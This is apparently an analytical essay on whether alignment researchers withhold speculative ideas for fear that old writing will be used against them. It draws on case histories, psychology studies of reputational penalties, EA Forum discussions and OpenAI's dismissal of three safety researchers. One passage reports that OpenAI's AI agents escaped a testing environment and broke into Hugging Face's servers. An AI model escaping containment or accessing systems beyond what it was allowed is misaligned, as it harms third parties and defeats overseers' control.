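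Helen Toner's case involved a finished, recent text. Toner was a director of OpenAI and a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023 the center published a policy paper she had co-written, which included a passage comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Within weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper had harmed the company. Toner later said he had also misled other directors to try to push her off the board. In November the board dismissed Altman, with her support. When he returned a few days later, she lost her board seat but kept her post at Georgetown.

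*Decoding Intentions* started the quarrel between Helen Toner and Sam Altman, although her vote to remove him is a more direct reason for her departure from OpenAI's board. Waiting until her ideas were better developed would not have protected her, because the paper caused trouble by criticising OpenAI while she sat on its board.

Collin Burns lost a government post in 2026, but no text is known to have played a part. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department picked Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, in April 2026 to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The department replaced him with Chris Fall before the hiring formalities were complete. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department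 had decided to move in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* later reported that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic.

This explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns had also speculated in a 2022 LessWrong post about how his research on finding out what language models know might fit into a wider alignment plan, but neither Mitchell nor SAN mentions the post.

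Burns and Christiano were candidates for senior posts at the same institute two years apart. Christiano had published alarming estimates and took up his post, while Burns lost his, apparently for reasons unrelated to his writing. The two cases are not fully comparable because the administration had changed in between, but in both the reported objection was to the candidate's associations.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

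The outcomes are easier to compare side by side.

| Person | Text | Age when used | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko | speculative forum post | 4 years, in Slate | lasting ridicule, mostly of Yudkowsky and LessWrong |
| Christiano | podcast estimate | about 1 year | appointed |
| Ovadya | policy submission | 5 years | no known loss |
| Amodei | essay, interviews, company slide | 9 months to several years | public dispute, kept his job |
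| Bostrom | offensive email | 26 years | university investigation; later departure had other causes too |
| Toner | finished policy paper | weeks | attempt to remove her from the board, which she later left |
| Burns | none known | – | lost the appointment |

Of the texts in the first four rows, only Roko's was a forum post. Journalists quoted a podcast even though a detailed post by Christiano was available, and Mills relied on an essay, interviews and a slide. Kirchner and colleagues had counted more than 2,000 items on the Alignment Forum by 2022, so one famous example from LessWrong looks like very few. The known harm from speculation also looks fairly mild, consisting mainly of ridicule, unwelcome labels and time spent replying.

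People mostly hear about old writing being used against its author when the author is famous, so dividing the known cases by the number of posts would not measure the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 50 prominent authors and 950 others. Each year, a prominent author has a 2% chance that someone uses an old text against them, and nine in ten such uses become public. For the others, the chance is 0.5%, and only one use in fifty becomes public, because the rest happen in hiring meetings or private messages.

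Over ten years, we would expect early writing to be used against prominent authors about 10 times and against less prominent authors about 48 times. The public would hear of about ten cases, nine of them involving prominent authors. If the risk to less prominent authors were ten times lower, they would face about 5 cases instead of 48, but the number of publicly known cases would fall only from ten to nine. Someone who reads the news could hardly tell the difference, though it would matter a lot to junior researchers.

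Fame affects how much old writing harms a researcher, as well as how often it is used against them. Christiano had the support of a Cabinet secretary and Amodei had a company, so an old text may harm people like them less than it would harm someone on a one-year grant. But few people would bother to investigate a junior researcher's old posts, and an employer in the field may know how to interpret a speculative one. The known cases don't show which of these matters more.

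Lost opportunities are hard to count because even the people who lose them may not know why. The Commerce Department never gave an official reason for dropping Burns, although his appointment was national news. An applicant who sends out twenty applications and receives twenty form letters can't tell whether one of the employers found an old post and disliked it. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher would have to take a random sample of people who were posting in some past year, including those who have since left the field, and find out what happened to each of them. The researcher would also need to ask the employers and funders, who may not remember or may not want to say.

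## How harshly are researchers judged for having been wrong in public?

Unrecorded losses in cases like these are hard to reconstruct, but researchers can measure something close to them by describing a scientist who turned out to be wrong and asking people what they think of that scientist. Other researchers have tracked what happens to authors after a journal withdraws one of their papers. Most of this work is about psychology and biomedicine and none of it is about alignment, so applying it to alignment researchers is an inference.

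### What scientists expect and what their peers report

The experiments mostly use failed replications, in which a second team repeats a study and does not get the original result. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) recruited 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, through social media and mailing lists. Each imagined that an independent laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding, and had published and blogged about it. About half were told to imagine that the finding was their own and one they were proud of, and the rest that it was another scientist's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either posted that they seemed to have been wrong or insisted that the effect was still real.

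Participants rated 15 statements about the scientist from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with higher scores meaning a worse reputation. The statements included suspecting questionable research practices and not wanting to collaborate. Scientists who imagined their own finding failing averaged 2.87, while those judging someone else averaged 2.24. That difference, about one standard deviation, is large for a psychology experiment. The difference was widest for suspicion of the scientist's other work.

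Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage. This may be right, but the first group predicted what "other scientists would" do, while the second reported what "I would" do. If people describe themselves as fairer than they are, the worried scientists could be closer to the truth. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so it cannot show how much a failed replication hurts a scientist's reputation. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, a later paper on the same worry, accepts that researchers are concerned but cites other evidence that the concern may be well-founded.

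The results on admitting error are less open to this objection, because they hold among people who were all judging someone else. These participants rated a scientist who admitted error at 2.09 and one who did not at 2.38, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Scientists imagining their own case expected admitting error to make almost no difference (2.85 against 2.90). They also seemed to expect an admission to make colleagues more suspicious of their other work, whereas it made the people judging someone else slightly less suspicious.

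### Being wrong and responding badly

Much of the evidence that the worry is justified comes from *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016), which surveyed 4,786 US adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers. Participants read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result and rated X's ability and ethics, then rated X again after each of eight possible sequels. The table gives some of the changes in US adults' ratings in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

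| What happened next | Change in perceived ability | Change in perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher reproduced the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X could not reproduce it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X could not reproduce it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without following up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

When another researcher failed to reproduce the result, participants' opinions of X fell slightly to moderately, and fell most if X criticised the replication. However, their opinions rose above the starting point if X agreed that the original result might be wrong or ran another study to find out why the results differed. Responding in these ways could raise participants' opinions of X more than a successful replication could.

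The worst ratings went to a researcher who simply moved on. This might worry people who post speculative ideas, since many of them never return to those ideas. Psychology researchers were more forgiving of moving on than the public was, perhaps because they knew how strongly their field rewards novelty. An author who offers an idea for others to test has also promised less than one who publishes a result. Still, a short note about what became of an old idea might help its author's reputation more than the author expects.

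In another part of the survey, participants compared a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. Both the public and the psychology researchers thought the scientist with certain results was better and more ethical. But the researchers, unlike the public, expected the scientist with exciting results to have the better chance of getting and keeping a job. These are beliefs about hiring rather than records of who was hired, but they suggest that a researcher who publishes speculative ideas could lose some of their colleagues' approval without harming their career.

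Readers outside science react similarly to self-criticism. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, showed German speakers an interview with a fictional psychologist about an old study of his. In the first of two experiments, 337 participants saw him either volunteer doubts about the study or say he had none. He seemed more honest and well-meaning when he expressed doubts, and no less expert. The second experiment added a version in which the subject never came up. The 288 people included in this analysis rated his expertise on a six-point scale, at 5.14 if he expressed doubts, 5.10 if the subject never came up and 4.56 if he called his findings definite. Expressing doubts made no significant difference compared with not raising the subject, so the first experiment's result was mostly a penalty for overconfidence.

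Altenmüller and colleagues discuss a study by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme that is closer to forum posting. In it, a science blogger admitted to an error in an old blog entry, and readers then thought the blogger more honest but less expert. The blogger had overgeneralised someone else's results, which may have looked careless. The fictional psychologist in the first experiment, by contrast, said he now knew more about methods. An alignment researcher disowning a post from 2016 can often truthfully say that they know more now, because the AI systems of that time left researchers to guess at so much.

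### What retractions do to real careers

The best data on real consequences come from retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper because of misconduct or a mistake. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, in *The career effects of scandal* (2017), found that when a biomedical scientist had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% compared with those of similar authors. Eminent scientists lost more than ordinary ones after fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign that eminence affected the penalty after honest mistakes.

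Who reports the error also seems to matter. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) followed about 45,000 earlier papers by 1,737 authors who had one retraction each. Five or more years later, these papers were cited 12.5% less than closely matched papers if someone else had reported the problem, but showed no significant loss if the authors had reported it themselves. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations in both cases, so readers stopped using the faulty work but did not hold a self-reported error against the author's earlier papers.

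Lu and colleagues' result is not enough to conclude that admitting an error protects a reputation. As they note, the errors that authors report themselves may be more innocent or easier to explain, and self-reports made up only about a fifth of the retractions they counted. But their result agrees with the experiments and, unlike them, concerns real authors.

Citation counts may understate the harm to junior researchers, who have few earlier papers to lose citations on and may leave research altogether. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) tracked 14,579 researchers whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Researchers within three years of their first paper were much more likely to leave than established ones,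 and those whose papers were retracted for misconduct or plagiarism were more likely to leave than those who had made a mistake.

Some researchers who leave research around the time of a retraction would have left anyway. For example, a student who writes one paper and then goes into industry counts as leaving around the retraction if the journal withdraws the paper quickly. To allow for this, Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 authors who had a paper retracted with others who had similar careers up to that point. The authors with retractions still left earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction had attracted more attention online and in the news. But about three quarters of retracted papers attracted no measurable attention in the six months before and after retraction. Authors who stayed in research went on to have more collaborators than similar authors without a retraction, although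 the colleagues they kept tended to be less senior.

*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) also reports that the penalty fell mainly on first authors, that it was harshest for those who had falsified or fabricated data, and that media coverage made it worse. The finding about first authors matters for forum posts, which usually have a single author who cannot share the blame.

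A retraction is far more serious than a mistaken forecast or a research idea that leads nowhere, because it comes with a formal notice and often an accusation. Failed replications are a better comparison, and the citation data on them are fairly reassuring. *Self-correction in science*, a 2022 study, found that retraction cut citations to a paper by more than half, but describes the effect of a failed replication as much weaker, if it exists at all. However, citations measure whether people still use a paper, and people can cite a paper without thinking well of its author.

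### Whether a hedge protects its author

Researchers who publish speculative posts often try to protect their reputations by saying how unsure they are. On average, this has very little effect on readers' trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies showed none individually. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) drew on 43 articles and found that admitting a gap in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random reader of a text that admits the gap would give a higher credibility rating than a random reader of one that doesn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the admission made no difference. Reporting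 that experts disagree had a small negative effect, and alignment posts often do this as well as admitting gaps.

An average near zero could hide two effects that cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, a 2024 report on randomised trials, mentions earlier evidence that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest and, to some people, less competent. The same happened to the blogger who admitted an error. If this holds for speculative posts, hedging gives an author some protection against seeming dishonest, but less against seeming incompetent.

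Who expresses the doubt also matters. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. They trusted the scientist more when the article included the scientist's own caveats, and thought the scientist no less expert. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, summarises a 2022 study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke, which found that calling research certain or uncertain had little effect on trust, but that readers saw researchers as more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty themselves.

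An author gets this credit only if the reader sees the hedge. A critic who quotes the claim without it can point out how weak the evidence was, as if the author had never noticed. No one seems to have studied how often quotations drop hedges, or what authors lose when they do. The nearest evidence is *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret differently worded conclusions. Participants took a sweeping statement, such as "the treatment helps patients", to apply more widely than one with "might" in it. They also found sweeping statements less credible than past-tense statements of a study's results. Cutting "might" from an old post could therefore make its author seem to have claimed more than they did.

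Most of these studies also measure trust in a claim that nobody has yet refuted. When people cite a post later, events have often contradicted it, and a reader who knows the outcome may give less weight to a "probably" than someone who read the post on the day it appeared.

### From a failed finding to an old speculation

In one respect, the experiments should exaggerate the risk to speculative authors. A psychologist whose published effect disappears had told readers it was real, while someone who posted a guess and labelled it as one made no such claim. If colleagues are fairly lenient towards the psychologist, they should be more lenient towards the person who guessed.

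But researchers who publish speculative ideas may also find it harder to recover. Researcher X gained respect by conceding after the evidence came in. A claim about AI systems that do not yet exist may stay unresolved for a decade, and until it is resolved the author cannot honestly concede. Refusing to concede may look like the stubbornness that participants punished.

A bigger difference is that the experiments measure what people think of a scientist who was wrong, while an alignment researcher may worry more about seeming strange, dangerous or disloyal. Critics who later use a researcher's writing against them are often not objecting to an error. Dario Amodei's critics, for example, objected to the future he seemed willing to consider, not to a failed forecast. Admitting a mistake does not answer that complaint, and may even confirm that the author once held the view.

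The audiences differ too. Ebersole and colleagues' participants knew nothing about Researcher X and had no reason to want X to fail. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study scientists who already have a reputation, or findings that rival camps defend and attack. A recent experiment by Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, does take readers' existing views into account. They expected stated uncertainty to lower trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raise it among sceptics. According to the title, the effect did depend on how well the evidence fitted what people already believed. A hedge might therefore help speculative authors most with readers who are inclined to disagree. But this may not apply to an opponent searching an archive for a damaging sentence,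 who isn't reading to make up their mind as a sceptical member of the public is.

### For which audiences do researchers overestimate the penalty?

Researchers probably overestimate how harshly ordinary colleagues will judge an honest mistake, especially one the author acknowledges. The comparison of self and other in Fetterman and Sassenberg is weak evidence by itself because the wording differed, but the survey by Ebersole and colleagues and the data on self-reported retractions are consistent with this conclusion. The public seems about as tolerant as scientists. It is less clear whether researchers misjudge the public, since these studies did not ask them how they expected the public to react.

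A mild penalty can still matter when many people apply for each job. Suppose that applicants' scores follow a bell curve and that an old blog post lowers one person's score by 0.3 standard deviations. If half of all applicants get a job, this person's chance falls from 50% to 38%. If only one in twenty does, it nearly halves, from 5% to about 2.6%. The 0.3 comes from surveys in which people rated an imaginary scientist, and real committees have much more information, so the true effect could be smaller. But a researcher applying for a very competitive job could reasonably worry about a loss of respect that most colleagues would hardly notice.

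There is almost no evidence that researchers overestimate how harshly their opponents will judge them. Average opinion is a poor guide to this risk, because one hostile reader out of thousands is enough to put an old post in front of a large audience. Fetterman and Sassenberg suggest that scientists may expect too much harshness because a few vocal critics lead them to misjudge what most of their colleagues think. Even if scientists do misjudge their colleagues in this way, the vocal critics are the people most likely to dig up an old post.

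## What do alignment researchers say keeps them from publishing?

No known survey has asked alignment researchers whether they hold ideas back for fear that someone will later cite their writing against them. The nearest evidence is a 20-person questionnaire on the EA Forum, an argument there about anonymous accounts, and scattered remarks by individuals. Some people clearly have this fear, but the evidence can't show how many. Most people who publicly explain why they don't post give other reasons.

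A proper survey of how often reputational risk keeps alignment researchers from publishing would be feasible. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. If 20% of a random sample of that size said they had held something back because of reputational risk, the true figure would probably lie between 13% and 27%, which is precise enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. But the researchers most worried about leaving a record may also be the least willing to respond.

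*"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, April 2026) comes close to addressing this question. It invited people with less than five years' experience at AI safety organisations to take an anonymous four-minute survey about what they keep to themselves at work. The survey covered technical disagreements, basic questions and complaints about the organisation, and the reasons it offered for staying silent included reputational risk, lack of confidence and not wanting to waste a senior colleague's time. No results seem to have appeared. Any results would mostly concern what junior staff don't tell their seniors, and someone who never contradicts a team leader might still post freely online. The invitation also described silence as a systemic failure, which may have attracted people who already agreed.

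James-Hartree supports the request with a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, in which 85% of employees reportedly withheld important information from their supervisors. The researchers interviewed 40 people, and the 85% includes anyone who had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Most people who have worked for a few years could probably say the same, so the figure is little help in judging how often people keep quiet.

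### Twenty replies and an open thread

Many people write about AI on the EA Forum, but most of its users are not alignment researchers. *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* (Pinsent, March 2024) asked readers what stopped them from posting, and twenty people filled in its anonymous form over the next four days.

*This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* (Pinsent, 2024) counts "too time-consuming" separately from "lack of time" in its results. Pinsent thought the first implied that the forum's standards were very high, and the second only that the person was busy. The distinction matters here because authors may spend extra hours on a post to protect their reputation, whereas being busy with other work doesn't reflect that motive.

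Pinsent also listed every concrete suggestion for making it easier to contribute. The suggestions were more posts that encourage participation, equal voting power for all users, small cash prizes, discussions in which participants could stay anonymous, and a way for commenters to admit that they had read only part of an article. Only the anonymous discussions would hide who was speaking. This suggests that reputation was not everyone's main concern, but the evidence is weak because only a minority of respondents suggested anything.

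Twenty replies are too few to measure how common a reason is. If four of the 20 had named a particular fear, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, even if the people who replied were a random sample of users. But they were volunteers who happened to see the question that week. The question also asked why people were reluctant to post, so users who post happily had no reason to answer.

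Of the sixteen other people who commented in the open thread beneath Pinsent's question, only MathiasKB mentioned hostile outsiders. MathiasKB wrote that beginners are scared of ridicule, while senior people don't have time to write to the forum's standard "without risking reputation". According to MathiasKB, some people read the forum "just to find ammunition for hit pieces" and would use a poorly worded comment from the leader of an organisation against them, so many good discussions happen in Signal groups, shared documents and email threads.

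This describes fear of later use well, but it is MathiasKB's impression of other people, not a report of personal experience. It also mixes in two other causes: senior people lack time, and on the forum they would have to answer many eloquent but mistaken comments or look as if they were dodging a hard question.

The other commenters mostly described things that happen within days of posting. JJ Hepburn had several unfinished drafts and found it stressful to post or even comment, because each downvote hurt more than an upvote helped. The drafts were short, but Hepburn felt the need to do ten times the work to cover every obvious exception. A user called mikbp complained that readers quickly downvote rough or unorthodox posts without explanation, so few people see them. Elisabeth Rieger wanted to post only ideas that were really new, but assumed by default that someone had already covered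 whatever seemed new to her. Nathan Young got 36 comments on a LessWrong post but six on a similar one on the EA Forum, which gave him little reason to write for the EA Forum.

Hepburn expects publishing to bring a large immediate loss, while Young expects only a small immediate benefit. Each would still have their complaint if the forum deleted every post after a month.

Will Howard, a developer on the forum, thought the discussion focused too much on the drawbacks of posting. A post takes many hours and usually earns no money, so he found it more useful to ask why anyone writes one. The reasons he gave were serious readers, jobs that people find through the forum, and influence over a community with a lot of money to give away. He also doubted that anyone should promise new authors gentle treatment, because readers who take an idea seriously will criticise it. If Howard is right that the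 benefits are often too small, even a slight fear or a little extra work could stop someone from posting.

The forum's content manager, tobytrem, had expected users to criticize ideas harshly and believed, as many did, that this kept people from posting. After four months in the job, tobytrem had seen much less harshness than expected. Readers usually downvoted a poor post quietly, and some posts that seemed open to attack received helpful comments. New users might therefore be afraid because of what they have heard rather than anything they have seen. But a content manager sees only the posts that people were willing to publish, which may not include those most open to attack.

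The whole thread has the same bias, because people who fear a permanent public record are unlikely to say so in a public comment under their own name. The anonymous form and throwaway accounts avoid some of that bias.

### The dispute over anonymous accounts

In early 2023 many people were criticising effective altruism on its own forum from "burner" accounts, which users create for a single post or controversy. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* argued that this showed the community was failing at something. If users were right to be afraid, it said, the community should change whatever made them afraid. But it also said that some of the anonymous comments amounted to cowardice.

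Many of the replies were about whether critics had anything to fear. One commenter suspected an information cascade, in which people copy each other's behaviour and mistake the copies for independent evidence. Suppose one person claims that public criticism cost them a job, and ten readers believe this and start posting anonymously. A newcomer then sees eleven frightened people, though their fear is based on a single claim. The commenter could believe that retaliation had happened at some point but doubted that it was widespread, especially since some of the anonymous posts were so mild. They asked for examples.

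Another sceptic pointed out that people may not give their real reasons. Fear of losing work is a more sympathetic reason for posting anonymously than fear of "being looked at funny", which sounds cowardly, so people with either fear have a reason to say they are worried about work. This commenter thought that effective altruist organisations retaliated about as much as other white-collar employers, but the cases the commenter knew of had more substantial causes than forum posts, such as material support for an institution that others disliked.

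The thread contained few examples. One commenter had heard of someone who lost an opportunity for not being a longtermist, a view the organisation could only have known from the person's public writing. But the story came from the rejected applicant, and the commenter warned that it might be a misunderstanding. Others cited PELTIV, a scrapped proposal at the Centre for Effective Altruism to score people who applied to its conferences. It reportedly gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI or for effective altruist organisations. This supports the fear that someone may be tracking people's views, but alignment researchers would have scored well under it.

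A few people described how employers behave. A commenter from the research organisation Rethink Priorities said the organisation ignored applicants' forum history when hiring and relied on test tasks. A colleague added that a very good post could lead to an invitation to apply but gave no advantage after that. Another commenter, who had criticised at least eight organisations in the movement, guessed that they had benefited overall from doing so. These reassurances come from people with secure positions or from the employers themselves. One person replied that such promises are unreliable, because people in power can say they won't punish dissent and then punish it anyway.

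Neither side had the data to settle this. The sceptics are right that a large number of burner accounts does not show that retaliation is common. But they asked for examples, and retaliation could easily happen without producing any, since applicants who never hear why they were rejected have none to offer. Fear can also deter researchers even if retaliation is rare, because a researcher who believes that employers search old posts will keep an idea private whether or not that belief is true.

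The dispute also concerns criticism of organisations more than speculation about AI, as does another post, *speak the truth even if your voice trembles*. That post says people probably often fear annoying an important funder by criticising ideas the funder supports, and argues that they should not let this stop them. An idea can also annoy a funder if it suggests that a favourite research programme will fail, but most speculative alignment ideas do not accuse anyone.

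One commenter in the burner thread had started using a burner account after Nick Bostrom's old email became news in January 2023. The commenter feared journalists "trawling for someone to quote" and posts turning up in Google searches, but was happy to say the same things openly at a local effective altruism group. Another commenter, who had been involved in effective altruism for a long time, did everything online under a pseudonym because of a professional job outside the movement.

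Promises from effective altruist employers can't help either commenter, because neither is worried about those employers. Both kept posting, so fear led them to withhold their names but not their ideas. The burner user also expected to be called a eugenicist, which suggests that the sensitive opinions were not about alignment.

### Dean Ball and the "silent consensus"

In July 2026, Dean Ball said he had stopped posting early versions of his ideas because of hostility. Ball writes about AI policy, advised the White House on it and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI.

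This is one person's account, and Ball is not an alignment researcher. He also has many more hostile readers than most people in the field. Still, his account is closer to an example of lost speculative writing than anything in the burner thread, because it was unfinished work that he stopped sharing. His remark does not show that he worried about being quoted years later, since readers can be hostile on the day something is posted. He also kept publishing, so many of his ideas probably still reached the public in a more finished form, though readers who once saw his early drafts may have lost a chance to correct him.

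In October, Dean Ball gave a lecture at Harvard on his best-known idea of the autumn, which he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry. He said the industry had largely accepted that AI would surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November he published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), and noted in it that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

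Ball told the Harvard audience that people share this unspoken belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Their silence may be self-censorship out of fear, but people also leave beliefs unspoken because they dislike them or because everyone they work with already takes them for granted. The Harvard Crimson quotes nothing from Ball about fear. He also opposes the belief, so he may not be the best judge of how many people hold it or why.

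Dario Amodei has also voiced the belief in public. He speculated about AI systems giving orders to people, and his critics later used those remarks against him. His experience might well make others more careful, but that argument would rest on his case, not on Ball's lecture. A better test would be to ask AI researchers the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names. If many more agreed anonymously, reputation would be a likely explanation for their silence. If the two answers matched, researchers would be keeping quiet about Ball's consensus for some other reason.

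### Ideas that seem too dangerous to share

Some researchers keep an idea private because they worry that it could help companies build more capable AI systems before anyone knows how to make those systems safe.

The argument for withholding assumes that progress on alignment may need many steps in sequence, while companies can speed up capabilities by assigning more people and computers. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is eight years away and the means to control it are ten years away. If publishing an idea speeds up alignment by three months but capabilities by six, the gap grows from two years to two years and three months, so publishing makes the world less safe even though it helps alignment.

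Reversing the two savings shrinks the gap to 1 year and 9 months, so people who disagree about withholding often disagree about which kind of work an idea would help more. An idea for checking a model's written reasoning for deception, such as Tamera Lanham's in 2022, seems likely to help safety more. An explanation of why one training method works better than another could easily do the opposite. The example also leaves out some drawbacks of withholding. Other people can't point out mistakes in an idea they haven't seen, and several may waste time working on it separately.

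The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went furthest in withholding its research. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to publish them. One reason was that its work might speed up AI capabilities. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without asking at every step whether they could safely share the result. In 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this approach had largely failed. Because it had published so little of that research, outsiders could learn little from the failure.

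MIRI's policy is good evidence that concern about information hazards can keep a lot of alignment research private even when nobody fears for their reputation. The two motives are harder to separate in individuals, because a researcher may fear becoming known as the person who gave away a dangerous idea. The sceptic's point about burner accounts also applies here. Among alignment researchers, saying that an idea is too dangerous to publish sounds responsible and even a little impressive, while saying that it might look stupid does not. Some of the people who cite danger may therefore really be worried about looking stupid.

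### Time, standards and careers

Lack of time is the most ordinary reason for not publishing, and it especially affects people with valuable knowledge. Someone who runs a research team or works in industry may be able to explain an idea over lunch but never have time to write it up. Others find writing difficult, especially in a second language, or have never thought of posting their ideas on a forum.

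Academics have another reason not to publish on forums. Universities base promotion largely on papers, books and grants, and give little or no credit for a long forum post. A professor who spends 30 hours on a post has 30 fewer hours for work that would count toward promotion, so there is less benefit to posting even if nobody reads the post with hostile intent.

Jonny Spicer, replying to Pinsent, defended a high bar for publishing, arguing that it keeps discussion useful. He cited the Alignment Forum, whose restrictions most people seem to value, and added that authors without time for a full post could write a quick take. Little is lost when a high bar keeps out a weak idea that would have wasted many readers' time, but readers can't check whether it also keeps out good ideas, because they never see what goes unpublished.

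High standards can also reflect concern for reputation. A researcher might be able to write up an idea in three hours but plan to spend another 27 answering objections in case a critic finds a gap. If they abandon the post after ten hours, they may truthfully say they ran out of time. But fear that the post would later be used against them also deterred them if they planned the extra work to leave a hostile reader nothing to quote, rather than to give readers the careful argument they deserve.

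### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employers' rules about what staff may share can prevent publication, and employees who are unsure what the rules allow may hold back more than they need to. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised this problem, although it was not about publishing speculative ideas.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had also led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Both had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

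On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said that messages inside and outside the company about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, everyone who remained would be left "guessing where the line is". They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

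The two sides agree on very little about the cause.

| | Employee's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | told verbally that it was about how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job | no individual reason made public |
| Wang | told that she had accessed an executive's email; she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it | no individual reason made public |
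| Balesni | believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests | no individual reason made public |
| All three | deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press | a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of the rules on handling information |

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details that would let an outsider check this. Companies often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal, so the lack of detail is not strong evidence for either side.

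Korbak and colleagues explain some of the disputed conduct in detail. Wang, for example, said that the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she reported it within minutes. The three also said the leaked article had damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. These details make their account easier to check, at least for people inside OpenAI, but the three are defending their reputations.

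Their claim that colleagues are afraid is plausible but second-hand. They give no numbers, and they had already left when the fear was supposedly spreading. Forlini quotes Wang telling the remaining staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". That warning could itself frighten people, whether or not it is true.

Uncertainty about the rules can strongly discourage posting even when dismissal is unlikely. Suppose an employee values their job 500 times as much as the benefit of posting one idea. They should then stay silent if they think the chance of losing the job over the post is greater than 1 in 500. A clear rule that allows the post brings their estimate close to zero, while a colleague's unexplained dismissal may raise it well above 1 in 500.

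Nobody had used an old text against Korbak, Wang or Balesni, and OpenAI's complaint was about information, not opinions. If their colleagues become quieter, it will be because they fear losing their jobs soon and because some of what they know is confidential. Someone could look for the effect by comparing how often safety researchers at OpenAI and at other companies post before and after October 2026. A fall at OpenAI alone would suggest that something there had changed. However, if OpenAI also tightened its rules after the dispute, the comparison could not show whether researchers were posting less out of fear or to follow the new rules.

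Employers can also make researchers fear how their words might be used later. A company that checks its researchers' writing for unflattering implications, as OpenAI reportedly did, may only let them speak in public if it trusts them to avoid quotable remarks. Researchers who want to keep that permission have to think about hostile journalists, even if they personally don't mind what journalists write.

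### Telling the causes apart

Researchers asked directly why they didn't publish may not know, or may prefer to give a respectable answer. Asking what would have changed their minds may work better, because each possible cause would produce a different pattern of answers.

| If this alone kept the idea back | Would the author share it under an untraceable pseudonym? | With trusted colleagues only? | In a post that vanished after a month? | If someone else wrote it up? |
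|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of later use | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fear of criticism from peers | usually | perhaps | no | perhaps |
| Information hazard | no | yes | no | no |
| Lack of time | no | perhaps, in a quick chat | no | yes |
| Employer's rules | no | only with colleagues cleared to see it | no | no |

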